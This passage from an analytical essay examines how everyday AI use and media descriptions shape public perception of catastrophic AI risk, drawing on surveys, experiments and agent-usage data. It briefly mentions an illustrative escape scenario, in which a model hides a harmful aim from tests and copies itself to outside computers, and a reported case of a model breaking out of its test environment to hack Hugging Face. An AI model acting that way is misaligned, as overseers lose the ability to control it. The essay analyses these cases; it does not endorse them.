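It is unclear whether the laboratory pattern carries over to such an event, but Hertwig and Wulff list about ten areas besides gambling in which description and experience lead to different responses, including medical judgments, consumer choice and financial risk-taking. They add that rare events do not explain the difference in all of them. Still, this range makes it less likely that the gap is peculiar to experiments in which people press buttons on a screen.

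A laboratory participant who presses the risky button might lose money on that press, whereas the office worker has little reason to think that her next letter could set off an AI catastrophe, especially if she believes the danger lies in more capable systems. Barron and colleagues found that 50 safe presses weakened a later warning, but that warning was about the same button the students had been pressing.

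She might still let her own experience influence her view of the larger danger. Suppose she has read 20 alarming reports about AI, and that whenever she considers the risk, five memories come to mind at random from those reports and her own uses. After 50 uses, the chance that all five are harmless uses is

(50/70)^5 = 0.19

After 700 uses, it is (700/720)^5, or 0.87. More use would make her less likely to recall the reports, even though it taught her nothing about catastrophe. But if each report is ten times as memorable as an ordinary use, it falls to 0.28. And if she thinks of letters and catastrophes as separate subjects, she will not recall her uses at all when she thinks about the danger. The numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured which memories people draw on when they judge this risk.

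### What experienced users let agents do

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to watch an automated system less closely because it has worked well so far. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for faults. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught the failures well in both conditions. So people can stop checking because they are busy, without concluding that the danger is gone.

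People also have good reason to rely on a system that works. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system when they had seen or read that it was more accurate. It adds that researchers do not yet know how well people adjust their reliance over repeated, natural conversations. A conversation offers more clues to an adviser's competence than a recommendation alone, but it also gives the adviser more ways to persuade.

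The best data on AI agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on "auto-approve". Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the increase is expected, because people who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt.

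The interruptions may be weak evidence of fear of harm. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 of them, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Interruption is also a poor substitute for approval when harm is quick, because a user probably can't stop a deletion that takes a second.

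Complacency is only one possible explanation. Users may have learned which tasks the agent handles well, or may have found the setting they prefer. The agent also improved. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that growing trust among the heaviest users may have contributed, along with more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

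The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who were nervous about the agent, or had a bad experience with it, had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

In a different kind of task, people with experience of AI relied on it less. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their own answer for an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people with experience of AI switched to it 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without. When the suggestion was right and their own answer was wrong, the experienced group switched 47.1% of the time and the others 51.0%. The difference was larger for bad advice, which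 is consistent with the experienced group having become somewhat better at spotting it.

A programmer who turns on auto-approval for Claude's file edits is accepting the risk of ordinary mistakes, such as broken code or a lost file. The choice can also matter for larger dangers, because an agent with more freedom has more opportunities to do harm. But it doesn't show that she thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

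### What users say about the danger

People who use AI more are less pessimistic about it. In a poll from about mid-2025, reported in *AI*, Gallup asked US adults whether AI is the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use to improve their lives, or is very different from earlier technologies and threatens to harm humans and society. Overall, 49% chose each view, but 71% of daily users of generative AI chose the first, compared with 35% of people who never used it.

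This 36-point difference is consistent with the argument, but enthusiasm for technology probably explains a good part of it. The poll also found a difference of roughly 20 points between people who did and did not use smart devices, such as robotic vacuum cleaners, even though using these devices provides no evidence about catastrophic risk. It seems more likely that people who are keen on new technology buy smart devices, try chatbots and expect AI to turn out well. Some owners of smart devices also use chatbots, so one cannot simply subtract 20 from 36 to estimate the effect of using chatbots.

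The Annenberg survey asked about particular effects over the next ten years. The table gives the share of each group that expected a negative impact. Light users had used AI once to a few times in the past month, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

| Expected a negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
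| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were far less pessimistic about the country and education, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. If uneventful use calmed people about AI in general, it should have calmed them about jobs too, since so few have lost one to AI. Users may also see every day how much of their work a chatbot can do, which would make them more worried about their jobs.

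Perceived benefit explains some of these answers at least as well. Someone who has learned a language with a chatbot may expect AI to be good for education because it helped her, whether or not she has thought about what could go wrong. Earlier in 2026, 72% of heavy users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey expected AI to benefit medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. As with the teenagers who liked smoking, liking AI could make people both use it more and worry about it less.

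Worry can also keep people from using AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians. Asked what stops people from using AI, 57% named privacy concerns and 32% named distrust of the companies that make it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) treats concern about AI's effects on society as a possible predictor of how often people use it.

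Such self-selection can widen the gap in worry between users and non-users even if nobody becomes more or less worried. Suppose that 80 of 100 people use AI, and that 32 of these users and 10 of the 20 non-users are worried. The worried then make up 40% of users and 50% of non-users. If eight worried users stop using AI, the worried make up 33% of users (24 of 72) and 64% of non-users (18 of 28). The gap has roughly tripled, from 10 to 31 percentage points.

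Something like this may have happened between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026. From early spring to summer, the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. Since 1,241 people answered both surveys, the researchers could check whether those who began to use AI more became less pessimistic. The published results do not include that comparison.

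None of the Annenberg questions concerns catastrophe, and the closest comparisons on human extinction do not support the argument. In late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reported YouGov's results. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covered extinction from any technology. Of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, almost the same as the 41% of all Americans. Both groups presumably use AI more than most people do, though knowing about AI or working in technology is not the same as using it.

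### Worry as use spread

Repeated surveys show no general decline in worry as AI use has spread. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose sharply from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has changed little since, and was again 52% in June 2026. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction rose from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in spring 2026.

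Jamie E and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, found that worry had risen since 2023 but hardly changed between summer 2024 and early 2025. They suggested that it might be levelling off as AI use became normal, but said that they would need another survey to be sure. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that such a trend can reverse within a year. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

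Young adults do not fit the argument well. In the earlier Gallup poll, 43% of people aged 18 to 29 used generative AI at least weekly, more than in any other age group. Yet the share of this age group who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found a similar rise in concern, from 31% in 2021 to 55%. Young adults may be worried mainly about finding work. In Gallup's survey, the share of them expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 percentage points in one year.

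These trends cannot rule out a calming effect, because it would be nearly invisible in them. Suppose that becoming a user lowers a person's chance of being worried by ten percentage points. Chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, so overall worry should have fallen by

0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points

which is less than the margin of error of a typical poll. Even an effect as large as the whole 25-point difference between Annenberg's non-users and heavy users would have lowered worry by only four points, and a few months of bad news could easily hide that. Surveys that merely show high concern in a country with many users have the same limitation. In Britain, for example, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and concluded that exposure had not built trust. But without knowing how worried the same people would have been if they had never used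 AI, one cannot tell whether exposure had reduced their concern.

### Who decides about deployment

Ordinary users decide whether to auto-approve an agent's actions, but not whether a company releases a more capable model. They could influence that decision as voters. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a small difference that could be due to chance. People who expect AI to be good for the country may still want it regulated.

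Voters can also take the danger seriously but give it little priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore named AI, compared with about 5% of other voters. The two groups were about as likely as each other to name AI, although rounding makes these percentages very approximate.

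Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. This resembles Weber's explanation of why global warming did not frighten people. But the poll did not compare users with non-users, and a person who can name only two issues may reasonably choose prices and health care because she expects politicians to do something about them. People look much more cautious when a question states both the risk and the precaution. In Noetel's survey, 80% of Australians supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, though they did not have to give anything up to say so.

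Developers see failed tests and internal incidents long before the public does, so their experience of AI is less uneventful than the office worker's. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI, while a larger group named the control or alignment of future systems. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry, though one might expect it to be lower in industry if close contact with commercial systems lowered researchers' sense of the danger. But researchers were asked only for their greatest worry, and someone who thinks catastrophe quite possible may worry more about misuse that is already happening.

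Developers' own record of releasing models without disaster could also mislead them. Ten such releases would rule out only a risk above about 26% per release, even if every release were an equally good test. A manager who has been through all ten may still find the eleventh routine. She will also have commercial reasons to release the model, so her decision to do so would not show that past releases had made her complacent.

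Officials learn about advanced AI mostly through briefings and reports, although many presumably also use chatbots for ordinary office tasks. None of these surveys covers officials separately. If uneventful use of AI does affect policy, it could do so through officials' own experience or through voters who do not press them to act, and these two possibilities would need different research.

### An experiment that could test the argument

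To find out whether uneventful use lowers the sense of catastrophic risk, researchers would have to choose at random who uses AI. They could recruit people who rarely use it and give a random half of them a free subscription and some training. They would ask everyone, beforehand and again after six months, how likely it is that AI will cause a disaster with more than a million deaths by 2035. They would also ask separately about ordinary errors.

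Not everyone with a subscription will use it, and some people without one will start anyway. Researchers should therefore compare the two groups as assigned and then adjust for the difference in use. If the subscription raises the share of regular users by 30 points and lowers the share of worried people by 3 points, the estimated effect on those who became users because of it is

3/30 = 10 percentage points

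This works only if the subscription affects worry solely through use of the AI. The subscription might also lead people to read more about AI, so the researchers would have to record what participants read. They could give a third group an equally useful program without AI, to see whether just receiving something helpful makes people more optimistic.

The study would have to be large. If 45% of people are worried initially, detecting that worry is five points lower in one group than in the other takes about 1,550 people in each, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Only some participants would change their habits, so even if using AI lowered the share who are worried by ten points, the difference between the groups could easily be only three points. Detecting that would take more than 4,000 people in each.

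A clear fall in worry would still not show that people had made a mistake. A second experiment could test whether they had by using an invented danger. Participants would run a simulated company and assign jobs to an AI agent. Half would learn that the agent might have a hidden fault that could ruin the company on any job. The other half would learn that the current agent is harmless but that its more powerful successor might have such a fault. Some people in each half would first work through 200 uneventful jobs, while the rest would do none. Everyone would then decide whether to pay for a safety test before putting the agent, or its successor, in charge of everything.

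The 200 safe jobs should make people less willing to pay only if they were told that any job could bring disaster. If people who were told that only the successor could be dangerous also become less willing to pay, the uneventful experience has led them to discount a danger that the safe jobs gave no evidence about. To see whether the drop comes from having done the jobs or just from knowing about them, the researchers could give another group a written report that the agent had completed 200 jobs without harm.

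## Whether described AI catastrophes offset the effect

If two years of uneventful use have lowered the office worker's sense of the danger, the articles she reads may have raised it again. Reading about an event can make it seem more likely in several ways, some of which work even if the account contains no evidence that it will happen.

### Imagination, lists and stories

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning, though neither group had learned anything new about the election. Carroll attributed this to the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can imagine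 it.

Hertwig and Wulff discuss such results as the "mere-presentation effect". They also cite evidence that people become more confident in an assertion when they encounter it repeatedly, whether or not it is true. The office worker might therefore find a scenario more convincing after reading it in five newspapers, even if all five took it from the same press release.

But trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertiveness judged themselves less assertive than people who had to recall six, presumably because 12 were hard to think of. A reader who tries and fails to picture how a chatbot could kill a million people may come away reassured.

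People usually assign an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. This is a central finding behind *support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. They asked Stanford students what share of deaths in the United States were due to different causes. Some students judged natural causes as a whole, while others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. Tversky and Koehler split unnatural causes in the same way, into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

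| Category | Estimate for the whole | Sum of the estimates for its parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

With the list, the students' estimates were more accurate for natural causes but less accurate for unnatural ones. Separate questions about engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control will probably also produce a higher total than one question about "an AI catastrophe". That difference alone does not show which estimate is more accurate, because the list may remind people of real dangers they had forgotten.

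A detailed story can even seem more likely than one of its own parts, an error known as the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported that one group of people gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, while another group gave 3.1% to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the earthquake supplies a cause that makes the flood easy to believe.

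AI scenarios often have more steps than that. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a model that can do most of its research | 50% | 50% |
| The model has a harmful aim | 30% | 15% |
| The company's tests miss it | 60% | 9% |
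| The model copies itself to outside computers | 30% | 2.7% |
| It causes more than a million deaths | 20% | 0.54% |

No single step seems far-fetched, and the five probabilities average 38%. A reader who judges the story by the average plausibility of its steps will estimate a probability about 70 times too high.

But multiplying can lead a reader to underestimate the risk if she treats the result as the total risk. The 0.54% covers only this story, and a catastrophe could happen in many other ways. A story can also give her good reason to raise her estimate by showing her a route to disaster that she had not known was possible.

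### Without an agreed probability

Researchers who found that readers overweight rare events had told those readers the probability. AI scenarios usually come with no probability, or with several that disagree. If the office worker reads one and then puts the chance of catastrophe at 8%, nobody can show that 8% is too high. An experiment can show that reading the scenario changed her answer, but not that she now overestimates or overweights the danger, and she might still be underestimating it.

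The laboratory result does not justify assuming that people who read about AI catastrophes will exaggerate the risk, because it comes from a different task, in which people distorted a probability they had been given.

Even a stated probability may deserve some adjustment. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

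P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million. A reader who judges the risk to be 11 times the stated figure would appear to overweight a tiny probability, although she has reasoned correctly.

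People's own estimates also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller.

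The lightning example may have lowered the answers, and a percentage scale may raise them, so neither median clearly shows what respondents believe. Readers may also mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number, as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes. A change of a few percentage points after reading an article looks small compared with the difference between the medians from the two question formats.

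### How experts turn scenarios into numbers

The 10% figures that Axios reported come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In this three-round Delphi survey, held between September and November 2025, experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, they distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The average number of points on the catastrophic level was treated as the probability of catastrophe.

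The highest of these was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That figure is for a scenario in which companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" instead, the figure fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept that description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

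The scale may have influenced the answers. An expert with no idea how bad things would get might spread the points evenly across the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe. With ten levels, the same expert would put 10% there. Many of the averages were well below 20%, so most experts must have done something more considered, but the number of levels could still have pulled their answers upwards.

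An average can also hide how much experts disagree. If 85 of 100 experts put a risk at 1% and the other 15 put it at 60%, the average is almost 10%, though nobody gave an answer near that. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed sharply about how many points to put on catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites for comparison a 2023 survey that found a similar spread among AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but the mean was 16.2%.

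A newspaper reader could easily misunderstand the finding that 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

If the catastrophes tended to happen together, the probability of at least one could be little more than 21.5%, the highest probability for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts about this combined probability. They think the risks are probably correlated and warn against inferring that experts consider at least one catastrophe likely. They also describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as verified frequencies.

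The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with, because people who care about AI risk are more likely to answer a long survey about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier survey of AI researchers because he thought that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Carroll's result makes that a reasonable concern, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure opinions about extinction without mentioning it.

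### What AI messages do to their readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on such messages. The three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

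The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about the same as a quarter of the readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

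The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, readers of the existential headlines also rated AI as somewhat more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of 10. This difference was on the edge of statistical significance and did not recur in the third. In every group, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

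The capability question is an imperfect measure of perceived probability. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and someone can believe that AI is capable of a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi separately asked about likelihood within ten years, but their main article reports the effect on that measure only for immediate harms.

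Longer texts have also clearly changed opinions, though not on every question. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 people in the analysis came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to catastrophe.

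Hou and colleagues compared answers from before and after people read the packet, but had no control group that answered twice and read nothing in between. Some of the change could therefore come from answering a second time, or from participants guessing what the researchers expected. The researchers also asked different questions about loss of control before and after, which makes a change in views on that topic harder to detect.

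Kestin and Soares asked audience members directly for a probability before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Both times, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate, and six lowered it.

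People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. But all the respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they gave their second estimates just after hearing it. There was no control group, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results.

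A more casual poll found a much smaller change. In the main round of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person saw one argument and estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment before and after. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. Only 20% of people raised their estimate, while 15% lowered it. One argument was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it among the most compelling.

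In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The samples are small and the analysis was informal, but the reversal matters because readers outside the study also see both sides. Newspaper articles about AI catastrophe, for example, often quote someone who thinks the idea is nonsense.

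Making a threat seem close may not help much either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest. This result may not apply to catastrophes, since people may feel they can judge their own situation when it comes to jobs.

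Descriptions of AI catastrophe therefore raise concern, usually modestly, among people who answer straight afterwards. None of these studies reports answers from weeks later, or separate results for people who use AI a lot and people who don't, so they can't show whether articles offset the effect of the office worker's two years.

### Do the two biases cancel?

No one has measured, in the same people and on the same scale, how far description makes people too worried and how far experience makes them too calm. Such a measurement would be the strongest evidence that the two errors balance and leave the public roughly right.

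Even if overestimates and underestimates cancelled out on average, many people would still be wrong about the risk. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 2%, and a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance is above 1%. Half the population reads about AI but hardly uses it, and puts the chance at 3.9%. The other half uses AI but hardly reads about it, and puts the chance at 0.1%. The average is right, but half the population will refuse a precaution that is worth taking. Balanced errors help only when the decision depends on the average, as when a government sets its safety budget by what citizens are willing to pay on average.

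The two groups also overlap more than this example implies, since the heaviest users of AI tend to have heard the most about it. Some technical researchers may be an exception. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts knew little about the main ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. These experts have much experience with AI but have encountered few descriptions of the danger, so the argument about uneventful experience predicts their lack of concern. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same correlation.

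Timing also matters, because the office worker uses her chatbot every day, while alarming articles appear irregularly. Suppose each article raises her estimate by 6 percentage points, about as much as the Harvard event did, and half of the increase fades every month. No study has measured how fast it fades. Six months after a single article, only 0.1 points would remain. If she read one such article every month, however, the increase would eventually range from 6 points just before each article to 12 just after. Whether descriptions offset the effect of experience would then depend mostly on how often the subject is in the news.

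Most importantly, the two effects may act on different things. The message experiments measured ratings and stated probabilities, while the laboratory evidence that experience makes people neglect rare events comes mainly from choices. Barron and Yechiam's students overestimated the chance of a loss and still took the gamble. Similarly, the office worker could say 8% after reading an article and still approve everything her AI agent suggests, in which case her high estimate would not offset her lack of caution.

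Researchers could test this by randomly assigning heavy and light users of AI to read either an account of a catastrophe or an unrelated text. They would then record each person's estimate of the risk and a choice that requires giving something up, both immediately and a month later. If the account raised estimates but did not change choices, or if it worked only on light users, the two biases would not be cancelling in the choices of heavy users.

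### Formats closer to experience

If people neglect what they have not experienced, communicators could let them draw simulated outcomes, which is closer to experience than reading a description. Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer found in 2011 that people answered probability problems more accurately after watching simulated outcomes than after reading a description. In a 2013 study by Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley, people who sampled a fund's possible returns and saw them build up into a graph put more money into the fund than people who read about it. Their overestimates of the chance of a loss were also smaller.

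An accurate simulation of a rare catastrophe can make people less afraid, because it would mostly show nothing happening, as using a chatbot does. What people saw would also depend largely on the probability chosen for the simulation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent prediction record) put it at 0.38%. A person who simulated the century 20 times would have a 54% chance of never seeing extinction at the experts' figure and a 93% chance at the superforecasters'.

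A designer could make sure that everyone sees a catastrophe, but then the simulation would misrepresent how often catastrophes happen. One disaster in 20 runs looks like a 5% risk, even with an explanatory note on the screen.

Another way is to show people a real failure. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants continuously rated messages about AI risk. In July, participants heard that people should worry because the heads of AI companies had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

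These focus groups did not use random assignment, and the script had other changes too, including an added admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the story described an event that had actually happened, which the warnings had not. Support for the proposed safety rules had not depended on the story, because participants in July already favoured them whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

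The focus groups also suggest that experience can override a description. The claim that AI makes people dumber did not persuade users because they did not think it was making *them* dumber, though they worried about children. Users can check that claim against their own lives, at least roughly, but they cannot check a claim about catastrophe that way, so a convincing story can influence them more.

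The strength of the evidence from a demonstrated failure depends on how many attempts were made. Suppose researchers test a model 1,000 times and publish one failure. If the model fails once in a million tests, they had only a 0.1% chance of finding one. If it fails once in 1,000, they had a 63% chance, and if it fails once in ten, they were practically certain to. The published failure is strong evidence against the one-in-a-million rate, but it hardly helps to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10. People who see only the failure may assume the higher rate. They may also forget that several more things would have to go wrong before a break-in like the one in the test led to a million deaths.

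Cumulative figures avoid the need for a vivid event. In 1978, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein used them to explain why so few Americans wore seat belts. A single car trip carried about a 1-in-3.5-million chance of death and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disabling injury, so drivers who left the belt off were almost always rewarded with a comfortable and harmless trip. Over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips, the chances came to

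1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 = 1.1% for death

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 = 33% for a disabling injury

People who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable towards seat belts than people who considered a single trip. This difference was in their attitudes, and people who approve of seat belts in a questionnaire may not wear one on a short drive.

The lifetime figures for driving rest on counts of real accidents, and a driver faces much the same danger on every trip. Neither is true of AI catastrophe. Extending a risk of 10% per five years over 50 years gives 65%, but if the true figure is 1% per five years, the result is under 10%. Any constant risk approaches certainty over a long enough period, so a communicator who is free to choose the period can make almost any danger look alarming.
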